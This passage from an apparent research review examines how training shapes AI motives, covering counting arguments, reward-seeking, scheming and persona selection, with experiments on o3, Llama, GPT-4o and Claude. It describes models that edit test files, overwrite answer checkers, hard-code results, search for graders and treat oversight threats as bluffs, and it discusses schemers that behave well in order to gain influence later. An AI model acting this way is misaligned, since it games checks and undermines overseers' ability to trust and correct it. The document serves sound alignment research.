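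A little well-chosen data can also help more than one would expect from counting the motives that still fit it. Davis cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a network learned to play a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this, although astronomically many strange rules would have fit those games too. If the developers of the medical chatbot knew the rater's misconceptions, they could do the equivalent by adding a few correctly labelled questions about them.

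### The red barn

The dispute resumed after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's website gives a reason why an AI might pursue something its developers never trained it to pursue: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the barn's owner, and most likely a collection of such things. Davis saw this as the kind of argument Belrose and Pope had criticised, and objected that the same reasoning would imply that deep learning can't do things it does well, such as recognising images.

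Davis made a similar complaint about an essay that pictures a trained AI as a complicated shape, one of many that would pass the same test about equally well. Davis argued that if training favours simple functions, the shapes are not equally likely, and anyone who expects a bad outcome has to explain why the simplest shape would be bad. The essay's author agreed that training favours simplicity but didn't think the bias was strong enough to remove the problem. Another participant said the conclusion holds either way, because developers don't know which training data would make the intended goal the simplest fit. Davis didn't dispute that this could be a serious problem, but thought it was a different problem from having too many possible shapes.

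The barn example does list motives without weighting them, but *If Anyone Builds It* also relies on an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet most people don't seek to donate sperm or eggs. This is evidence of what a selection process actually did, rather than a count of what it might have done. The analogy is weak here because evolution had no equivalent of a pretrained model, which already has a concept of the goal before selection begins.

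### How the grouping changes the answer

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the measure problem with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is drawn at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle has no single value until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. It is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose a random point in the disc as the chord's midpoint.

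The same thing happens with motives. Suppose one intended value, 64 approval concepts, 4 versions of reward and 1,000 long-term goals all fit the chatbot's ratings. These numbers are invented. Each row of the table spreads probability evenly in a different way.

| What gets equal probability | Intended value | Approval | Reward | Long-term goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each individual motive | 0.1% | 6% | 0.4% | 93.5% |
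| Each of the four types | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| "Intended" and "not intended", then each type within them | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The intended value's share ranges from 0.1% to 50% across the three rows, although the evidence is the same in each. Splitting the intended value into obedience, helpfulness and loyalty to a written constitution would triple its number of entries in the first row and leave the other two rows unchanged.

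A commenter on the 2026 post replied that the choice of measure isn't entirely arbitrary, because friendly goals take up a tiny share under almost any measure unless someone builds specific information about them into it. The post's author answered with an analogy: hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces clever animals with legs. The commenter also accepted that the main task is to find out how training changes the starting odds, and guessed, with numbers made up for illustration, that pretraining alone might raise the chance of a friendly AI from practically nothing to about 20 per cent. Fine-tuning begins after pretraining has changed the odds, so a count over random networks is weak evidence of which motive fine-tuning will select.

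### The majority with long-term goals

If individual goals deserve equal weight, the count favours long-term goals over both approval and the intended value. The argument from many opinions then fails by its own reasoning as a case for approval, because 64 approval concepts are few compared with all the things a schemer could want. Byrnes notes that this depends on scheming being a real possibility for the model. A network that plays a simple video game can't reason that good behaviour now will serve its goals later, so no number of long-term goals would make it a schemer.

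A critic of Carlsmith's report argued that the number of possible goals is also a poor guide to the number of networks. The critic's example is an image generator that first draws a llama internally, then deletes it and draws what the user asked for. The huge number of possible llamas doesn't make such generators common, because the weights that draw and delete the llama have to be set correctly, while a generator that doesn't need those weights can leave them at almost any value. Likewise, suppose a schemer's goal and the planning that leads from it to good behaviour take up 300 bits of a network's weights, and 2^100 settings of those bits would work. A network that pursues approval directly doesn't need those bits, so they could have any of 2^300 settings, and such networks would outnumber schemers by 2^200 to 1.

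Hubinger replied that a model which directly aims to please has its own disadvantage, because it has to store a specification of what doing well in training means. He was unsure which of the two was more likely, but expected both to be more likely than a model with the intended goal in most cases that matter. A pretrained chatbot may need only a short specification, because it can point to what it already knows about approval.

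## How reinforcement learning favours or disfavours pursuit of reward

Counting motives misses one advantage of reward, which is that it is a single goal that applies to every task a developer can score. A chatbot that wants patients to recover has no goal to pursue when a user asks it to tidy a spreadsheet, but one that wants high marks can pursue them in both medical and spreadsheet tasks. However, reward is an abstract concept. Patients are mentioned widely on the web, while the number that a training algorithm uses to adjust a network appears mainly in text about AI training. There is much more text about pupils who work for marks, and a model could extend that idea to itself, but only if it also represents itself as something that people or programs grade.

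A pointer to "reward" also has to pick out one of several quantities. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning often strengthens each action in proportion to its return,

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward right after the action, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A model might want a high return on its current action, a high total for the whole task, or simply to be the model that the developers deploy. Language models usually get one reward at the end of a task. Every action then has the same return, and a model that wants a high return behaves exactly like one that wants a high total. Redwood Research argues that the reasons for expecting any one of these goals are equally good reasons for expecting the others.

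### What a reward does to a network

A goal can be simple without training ever producing it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become something the system wants. In the simplest algorithms of this kind, each answer changes the network's weights by

step size × reward × gradient of log P(answer | prompt)

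Reward here only scales the weight updates. The network doesn't receive it as an input and needn't represent it. When advice about burns gets a high reward, the update strengthens whatever computation produced the advice, such as one about skin and cold water.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens patterns such as "if there is rubbish in front of me, grab it". The robot may later work out what the button does, but no reward has strengthened a thought about the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to start chasing it. One possible objection is that an early thought such as "putting this away will bring reward" could be strengthened by luck. Turner answers that in a blue room the same could happen to "putting this away will make the wall blue", and asks why anyone would single out either thought.

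Turner's essay mainly argues against the inference that a system selected for high reward must want reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, training selects for reaching the goal as strongly as for getting reward. If the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. The theorems that guarantee reinforcement learning finds the behaviour with the highest reward rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world, where an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner also expects a capable agent that already cares about tidying to avoid pressing a button that gives it reward, because pressing it would turn the agent into one that cares about buttons.

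Turner concedes in his essay that if training covers many kinds of task, such as mazes and sonnets, every task can strengthen thoughts about reward, while thoughts about mazes get stronger only in mazes. This matters a great deal for language models, but Turner said he had not yet tried to analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained one. Unlike the robot, which learns about rubbish long before it learns about its button, a language model has a concept of reward before it earns any. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model that cares mainly about the reward signal itself.

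His argument therefore shows that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed. How likely it is depends on how often a model is already thinking about reward when it is rewarded, and on whether those thoughts help it score well.

### Motives that earn full marks

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also describes patterns that gain or lose strength, and works out where many updates would lead. A pattern's influence is how much the model's choices would change without it. Its fitness is how much the behaviour it causes adds to that influence. The essay's example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a reward model's score. An agent that wants to pass the correct tests is fairly fit. It would be fitter if it also passed the tests that contain mistakes and wrote whatever the reward model scores highly.

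Three different kinds of motive are as fit as possible in this example: reward-seeking, scheming, and mixtures of narrow motives, such as wanting to pass every test and liking whatever the reward model prefers. The intended value is usually slightly less fit.

| Motive | Why it scores well | What could hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Aims at the score directly | Has to work out how each task is scored |
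| Scheming | Needs a good score to gain influence later | Requires extra reasoning about the future, and may trade score for a chance to act |
| Mixture of narrow motives | Includes one suited to each kind of scoring | Offers little guidance on a new kind of task |
| Intended value | Scores well wherever the scoring is accurate | Loses marks wherever the scoring is flawed |

The top three can earn identical rewards, so which one training favours depends on what the essay calls the implicit prior, which includes simplicity, speed and the habits a model brings from pretraining. A mixture is fast because a habit needs no reasoning about scores, but it does worse when training introduces a task for which the model has no suitable habit. If the model still knows which actions would score well, reinforcement learning strengthens the general motive that uses this knowledge. The essay compares this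 to pretraining, in which rules that help to predict many texts are strengthened more than rules that help with one. But developers may use only a few scoring methods, in which case one narrow motive for each could be enough.

The intended value could still remain dominant if it starts with a large enough advantage, for instance because a written specification has made it salient. The model could then learn a few narrow bad habits that earn the remaining reward, while the intended value drives nearly all its other behaviour. In a footnote, the essay raises the possibility that training would change a model's beliefs but not its goals. For example, an aligned coding agent that loses reward for refusing to hard-code the expected answer to a faulty test might come to believe that the developers want answers hard-coded, and keep trying to do what they want. This agent would stop once someone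 convinced it otherwise, but a reward-seeker would continue for as long as hard-coding earned reward.

Developers can also change which motives are selected for. Inoculation prompting changes the instructions during training to match the behaviour that earns reward, so that a model that follows instructions loses less reward. Another technique is to offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful and truthfully tell it that the offer is real. A pure reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it or decide not to deploy it. Once developers run such tests, reward-seeking is no longer the most strongly selected motive, but the tests favour both models with the intended value and schemers that can recognise the tests.

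### A race between general and local skill

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument about many tasks into a small mathematical model. It sorts a language model's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that don't. Let p be the share that do, R the average reward of those attempts (reward-seeking skill), and L the average reward of the rest (local skill). Then

average reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L

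Raising p by a small amount changes the average by R − L times that amount. The model expresses p through its log-odds z, so that p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Gradient ascent on the average reward therefore changes z at the rate

a × p(1 − p) × (R − L)

where a is a learning speed. Multiplying by the slope again gives the growth of p itself:

a × p²(1 − p)² × (R − L)

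So p rises only while reasoning about reward earns more reward than not doing so. It also rises very slowly when it starts low: for the same gap in skill between the two, p grows about 640 times as fast at 50 per cent as at 1 per cent.

Meanwhile, the model gets better at the task without thinking about reward. The log-odds of L grow at the rate b × (1 − p) × L(1 − L), where b is another learning speed. When p is small, nearly all the practice improves local skill. If L reaches R before p has grown much, the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears.

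Variety in training changes this race. Suppose there are N similar tasks, and that a habit of reasoning about reward carries over completely from one to another, while local skill doesn't carry over at all. All N tasks then push z in the same direction, but each local skill improves only through its own task. While p is small, its growth is close to a × N × p² × (R − L), which means that

1/p falls at the rate a × N × (R − L)

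A model that reasons about reward in one attempt out of 200 starts with 1/p at 200, and has to bring that close to 1 before local skill catches up. If G is the gap R − L added up over the time until then, reward-seeking takes over when, roughly,

starting p > 1 / (a × N × G)

In an invented example, if R stays fixed at 0.6, L starts at 0.2 and both learning speeds are 1, then G is about 1.9.

| Number of tasks | Starting share of reward-seeking attempts needed |
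|---|---|
| 10 | About 5 per cent |
| 100 | About 0.5 per cent |
| 1,000 | About 0.05 per cent |

With ten times as many tasks, the required starting level of reward-seeking is ten times lower. *Physics of RL* also reports simulations with up to 10,000 tasks that differ in difficulty and in how much they have in common. Reward-seeking again became more common as the variety of tasks increased, provided that it had a skill advantage on average and transferred between tasks at least as well as local skill did.

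These conditions are hard to meet. If local skill carried over just as completely, both sides would speed up by the same factor and N would cancel out. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many tasks and has nothing to do with reward. The advantage in skill isn't guaranteed either. Thinking about the marker doesn't improve the medical chatbot's advice on burns, so R and L are equal there, and only questions like the one about colds create a gap. But a model that reasons about reward can also use what it has learned about medicine. The post mentions a version in which local learning raises R too, which makes it easier for reward-seeking to win.

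Nothing in the equations is specific to reward. A habit of asking what the user needs also carries over from medicine to spreadsheets, and it would gain from variety in the same way. The toy model is therefore a better argument that training favours general motives over narrow ones than that it favours reward over the intended value. Whether it favours reward or the intended value depends on how often the scoring is wrong and which of the two the model starts with. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* makes a similar point about what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first.

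Nobody has yet measured these quantities in a real training run. The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as treating each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and proposes testing them in small language models whose skills and initial tendencies researchers can control.

### From knowing about reward to pursuing it

Researchers have taught models about reward to see whether they would act on the knowledge. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those quirks. The model also exploited quirks left out of the later training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Their documents described 52 quirks, such as higher scores for film recommendations,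 numbers with needless decimal places and recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model on pairs of answers, one high-reward and one low-reward, leaving out every example that involved any of five quirks. Training on the other quirks made the model exploit those five more often too.

Film recommendations and decimal places have little in common except that the documents said reward models favour both. Training therefore seems to have strengthened something like a general tendency to do what reward models favour, with the model drawing the specific behaviours from the documents. A looser association could also explain the result. Because the documents presented the quirks together, the model may have learned to produce anything on that list. The researchers found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited a quirk and when it processed the documents, which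 fits either explanation.

The type of training mattered. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only to imitate high-reward answers, it didn't extend the behaviour to the five missing quirks. One possible reason is that pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one isolates what makes the difference in score. The setup also encouraged reward-seeking much more than ordinary ratings do, because the researchers prompted the model to exploit quirks when they collected the answers, and the reward counted the quirks directly.

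Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), tested the effect of training on documents alone. One set described a fictional Claude that always tries to maximise reward and cheats whenever it can, and the other described a Claude that never cheats. Neither set contained examples of cheating. The largest pretrained model in the main series cheated on 4.7 per cent of test tasks before this training, 9.1 per cent after the first set and 3.5 per cent after the second. Its private reasoning mentioned seeking reward in 0.5 per cent of cases before the training and 7.3 per cent after the first set. This increase was bigger in larger models.

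The documents about an honest Claude also raised the rate of reward-seeking reasoning in the largest model to 2.2 per cent, even though cheating fell. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of the documents included the claim that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. A model can evidently think about reward more and cheat less if it believes that honest work is rewarded. However, the experiment can't distinguish a wish for reward from imitation of the Claude in the documents, because they described how Claude behaves.

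Later training weakened these effects. Realistic fine-tuning removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the code that checks an answer. But a further test suggests that the documents still influenced the models. Hu and colleagues first trained models to be helpful, which made reward-seeking reasoning rare in all of them, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded both honest and cheating solutions. All the models began to cheat more, but those trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

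This is roughly what the toy model predicts if documents raise the starting value of p. In the invented example above, reward-seeking takes over after just over 100 tasks in a model that starts at 0.5 per cent, and after about seven in one that starts at 7.3 per cent. The comparison is only illustrative, but it shows how text about AI training could matter even when it has little effect on behaviour at first.

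### Reward in the reasoning of frontier models

Researchers in these experiments set out to teach models about reward, but commercial training runs have produced similar reasoning unintentionally. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning behind o3, before any safety training. OpenAI used a second model to look for reasoning about grading or oversight that went beyond the scenario in the prompt. Such reasoning became more common in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this part of training included no alignment tasks.

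In a task about falsifying records, the share of attempts with this kind of reasoning rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't simply due to the model writing more. The model also searched its working files for a grader more often. But more reasoning about reward didn't always change the model's behaviour. In a survey that tested whether it would hide a desire for power, its reasoning covered more and more theories about what would earn reward, but its rate of misbehaviour ended up close to where it began.

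The experiments by Højmark and colleagues are more informative about motives, because they changed what the model believed about its grader and measured the effect. Besides the test of honesty, they used neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and set the grader's preference against the preferences of users or OpenAI's leaders, or against European law. Across four checkpoints of the o3 run and 14 sets of tasks, the model on average increasingly favoured the grader's preference over each of these alternatives. When the documents set two of the alternatives against each other instead, the model's choices between them changed little.

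That makes a general increase in obedience an unlikely explanation. Højmark and colleagues also examined several other explanations, including better recall of the documents and longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the rise. The increase was clear in short programming problems, but results were mixed in some other tasks, and all of these results come from one training run.

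They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems, and that had learned to pass by editing the test files. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b, swapping the grader's stated preference changed how often the model used one coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 before the training. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the figure rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, and quotation marks have nothing to do with it, so learning one way to cheat had apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general. (Learning to cheat at coding can also lead to wider misbehaviour, as the *research note on negated reward hacking* recounts, though results have varied.)

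*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) comes closer to Turner's standard for a reward optimiser, a system that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The prompt asks for either an odd or an even number, and a line of hidden-looking data indicates that the other kind earns reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed this hint more often than the early one did. It did the same when the label was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", which suggests that the model was responding to the label's meaning and not just to an unusual line in the prompt. It even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously unreadable programming language, which it had to decode by reasoning alone.

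The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would read its reasoning if it did. In some of these cases, it concluded that the threat was a bluff. No real reward depended on the number, so a model that interpreted the hint as what the user really wanted would have behaved the same way. The explicit instructions make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

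Commenters on the post disagreed about the model's motive. One argued that a schemer would avoid revealing itself over something so trivial, so the model probably wanted reward for its own sake. Another replied that a schemer could reasonably expect no serious consequences, and that the model's reasoning was too convoluted to tell which motive it had. Either way, a model that acts on what it expects to score highly is a reward-seeker in the sense used here.

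The finished o3 followed the hints less often than the late checkpoint, which suggests that safety training can counteract the tendency. It is unclear how deep this effect goes. In a task with no honest solution, OpenAI found reasoning about grading or oversight in 62.1 per cent of attempts before the later training and 58.3 per cent afterwards. In the task about falsifying records, the share fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misbehaviour nearly vanished. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for better reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

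## Fine-tuning as selection among characters the model already knows

When o3 worked out what its grader would reward, it did something that people in its training text often do. Pupils try to guess what examiners want, and job applicants say what they think the interviewer hopes to hear. A model that can predict such people might come to seek reward just by answering as one of them would. Fine-tuning would then change which familiar character the model plays, and the model would take on that character's motives.

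Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate a huge range of personas, or characters with traits and goals. These include real people, invented characters and AI systems. Fine-tuning then refines the model's idea of one persona, the Assistant, who speaks the chatbot's lines in every conversation. They recommend predicting what a chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

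They don't claim the idea is new. Andreas made a similar proposal in 2022, and so did a writer known as janus, who described language models as simulators. In 2021, Askell and colleagues had turned a pretrained model into a rudimentary assistant without fine-tuning. They put fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant at the start of the prompt, and the model continued in the same way.

Under the theory, fine-tuning can still teach new skills, such as the special syntax a chatbot uses to operate tools, which no character in the pretraining text knew. It also doesn't have to select a single character, but leaves a range of possible Assistants that the conversation so far narrows further.

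### How one rewarded answer changes the odds

In the strictest version of the theory, fine-tuning works like conditioning a probability distribution. Each answer that training rewards is evidence about who the Assistant is, and Bayes' rule gives the new weight of each character:

P(character | answer) = P(character) × P(answer | character) / P(answer)

Andreas's small network made this kind of inference when it identified an article's author from the first few words, but it had to start again with each new article. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so what the model infers about the Assistant during fine-tuning persists after training.

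Suppose the medical chatbot could play any of three characters. A user writes that they always knew antibiotics would clear up their cold, and training rewards an answer that congratulates them on being right.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of giving this answer | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good assistant | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Sycophant | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Trainee who calculates grades | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

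The overall chance of the answer is 0.03 + 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.28, and each character's new weight is its share of that total. Rewarding one flattering falsehood is enough to make the sycophant the most likely character. If each character corrects the user whenever it doesn't flatter them, rewarding three corrections would reverse this and bring the good assistant's weight back to about 0.66.

Rewarding an ordinary helpful answer barely changes the characters' weights. If the three characters give the right advice about a burn with probabilities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.92, their weights go from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.60, 0.29 and 0.10. But small differences compound if they always favour the same character. A sycophant might give all its medical advice in a slightly warmer tone, and raters might like that. If a character is just 1 per cent likelier than its rival to give each of a thousand rewarded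 answers, its weight relative to the rival's grows by a factor of about 20,000.

The sycophant and the trainee are much harder to tell apart, because they flatter the user about equally often. With these numbers, the trainee would overtake the sycophant only after eight rewarded falsehoods. Changing the marking scheme would separate them sooner, since only the trainee would adjust.

Real training doesn't fit this description exactly. For example, a large learning step in effect counts one answer several times. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

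### Why a familiar character may be the simplest solution

A network can learn to pursue goals without any characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues cite networks that began with random weights, saw no human games, and still learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. They expect language models to be different because pretraining has already taught these models to simulate agents with many kinds of goals in many circumstances. Fine-tuning trains them to do something similar, which is to converse in the style of a knowledgeable, decent person. Marks and colleagues compare gradient descent to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands instead of starting afresh.

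This argument is about description length given what the network already knows. Hubinger divided a model into a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. A character learned in pretraining supplies both the goal and a way of acting on it, so "answer as a conscientious doctor would" could be a very short instruction.

If that is right, training selects among characters, each with a set of related traits, rather than among isolated concepts. A doctor who cares whether patients recover probably also admits to being unsure. A flatterer who agrees with someone about antibiotics probably also praises bad poems, and a trainee who works out what will earn a good grade may work harder when someone is marking. Ratings on one topic can therefore change the model's behaviour on unrated topics.

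Marks and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must keep its instructions confidential. Developers could train it to answer that it has no such instructions or that it can't discuss them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so the theory predicts that training on it would favour a character that is more willing to lie in other situations.

The bundle can also include things that nobody trained for. When researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model named the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model apparently drew on stories about dangerous AI, which often feature that goal. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training text.

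The outcome also depends on which other characters the chatbot can play. Most people who recommend antibiotics for a cold sincerely believe in them. Suppose the characters include a kind but misinformed doctor, who takes 0.1 of the good assistant's starting weight and gives the rewarded answer nine times out of ten. The doctor ends up with a weight of about 0.25. A chatbot that played this character would be wrong about colds, and perhaps about vitamin C, but it wouldn't tell other users what they wanted to hear.

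### Traits inside the network

In 2025 Runjin Chen and four colleagues reported that traits such as malice and sycophancy correspond to directions in a network's internal activity, which they called persona vectors. Each vector is the model's average activity when a prompt brings out the trait minus its average activity when a prompt brings out the opposite. The directions for agreement that Vennemeyer and colleagues found are also differences between two averages. Adding a multiple of a persona vector to the model's activity while it writes makes the trait stronger.

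In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues studied when these directions form, using versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved throughout its pretraining. They looked at malice, rudeness, humour and sycophancy. A pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex who had one of these traits and let the model continue the story.

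They could extract working vectors after just 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The vectors may have existed earlier, but the model couldn't yet write coherently enough to test for them. The earliest vectors pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, but they still influenced the finished chat model. The sycophancy vector changed least of the four. Steering was far from fully effective. In one set of tests, it raised the average malice score from about 2 to about 14 out of 100.

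Later training changed how strongly the vectors affected the model. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the rudeness vector's effect. Preference training, which used pairs of better and worse answers, weakened the effects of the malice and sycophancy vectors. It made sycophancy harder to bring out in this case, so such training needn't favour a sycophantic character. The main results also held for Apertus-8B, a second open model, although malice vectors from much of its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished version.

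These vectors represent traits, and the claim about bundles holds only if traits change together. Malice and rudeness did develop in parallel. But in Llama, agreement about facts and agreement about opinions seemed to be partly separate habits, and such a loose bundle would be little help in predicting how a model behaves in new situations.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a whole character. They studied versions of GPT-4o that misbehaved widely after fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow area. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled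 misbehaviour best.

The strongest feature was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the misbehaving versions behave better. In their main comparison, the rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It was already much more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misbehaviour. When the bad examples were health advice, misbehaviour became visible at 25 per cent. This is roughly what we would expect if training makes a character gradually more probable before it is likely enough to appear in the model's answers.

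Wang and colleagues suggest that training amplifies such a character because this makes the bad answers more probable, which reduces the loss. But steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal suggestions and no more factual errors, which came instead from steering with a sarcasm feature. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the one produced by any single feature, so training seems to have created mixtures.

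In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to four open models. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of cases. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

### Where the Assistant sits

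In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of characters by asking three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They recorded each model's average activity in each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The main direction was nearly the same in every model, and the roles' positions along it had correlations above 0.92 between models. Fantastical characters were at one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants were at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from one end of this direction, but it was somewhere in the middle on the next nine.

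To test whether fine-tuning had created the axis, they took it from fine-tuned models and used it to steer the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama. When completing phrases such as "My job is to", the steered models more often answered as a therapist or consultant would, and less often described a spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. This is good evidence that the Assistant builds on helpful human characters from pretraining. It doesn't show whether those characters are honest helpers or agreeable ones, since both would call themselves friendly.

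Fine-tuning also seems to tie models only loosely to the Assistant character. The models stayed near their usual position on the axis in conversations about coding, but drifted away when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The further a model had drifted, the more likely it was to answer a harmful request, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers to one set of prompts by nearly 60 per cent, without making the models less capable, by keeping activity along the axis from falling below a set level.

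The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance from the Assistant isn't the same as harmfulness.

Even a character that developers add on purpose may have little effect before fine-tuning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. By the end of pretraining, these models scored 52.1 per cent on a test of the intended values and ordinary models scored 49.3 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference appeared after fine-tuning had tied the chatbot to that persona.

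### Is anyone behind the mask?

The theory would be most useful if the Assistant's character explained everything a chatbot does, because developers would then only have to get the character right. Marks and colleagues don't know whether the character explains everything, and they describe several possibilities. They illustrate one with the shoggoth, an alien monster from horror fiction that internet cartoons show wearing a friendly mask.

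| View | What is behind the Assistant | How the chatbot could come to pursue approval |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulator with no goals | The Assistant wants people to like it |
| Router | A simple mechanism that picks characters | The mechanism picks whichever character gets good ratings |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | The actor wants applause |
| Shoggoth | An agent with goals of its own, perhaps alien ones | Approval serves the agent's other goals |

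The RLHF Book recounts a 2023 dispute over whether there is anything under the masks. The writer Gwern objected that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. That is true, and it is consistent with the operating-system view. Something can do all the computing without having goals of its own, as a computer does when it runs a chess program.

A router, which switches a model between characters, is the most awkward case for anyone who wants to judge a chatbot by its character. Suppose developers train a model to keep users talking. It could learn to keep several personalities ready, estimate how bored the user is, and switch personalities when that estimate rises. The system as a whole would pursue engagement, although none of its characters wanted engagement.

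A router could pursue approval in the same way. If the medical chatbot detects a user who believes in antibiotics, it could switch from the careful doctor to the misinformed one. Neither doctor flatters or lies, so a test for dishonest characters would find none, yet users hear what they already believe. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude and to work poorly in situations unlike those in training. Its goal would also be fairly easy to guess from what the training rewarded.

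One of their experiments shows that fine-tuning affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, a maths problem about dice that the model likes and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The message stopped before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It gave "heads", which meant the dice problem, a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probabilities.

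A network that only simulates users should have no preference about a coin. The result could mean that the network itself now has preferences, or just that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters. But outside conversations, fine-tuned models mostly behave like pretrained ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. A hidden agent with steady goals would probably show itself more often.

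The evidence from inside networks may make the theory look better than it is. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would mainly find those. Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-4o has a similar problem. They trained their autoencoder on pretraining text, so it was well suited to finding old characters but poorly suited to finding anything that fine-tuning had built from scratch. One study that looked for new features found that they made up under 1 per cent of the total, but even a few could matter a great deal.

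### Critics and heavier training

A commenter on the essay complained that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. The complaint is fair because, in the medical example, rewarding one falsehood about colds favours a flatterer or a misinformed doctor depending on the starting weights, which nobody has measured. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes testing the theory by checking how much of a fine-tuned model's behaviour researchers can work out from the pretrained model alone. If the theory is right, they should be able to work out a lot of it, or all of it if the strongest version holds.

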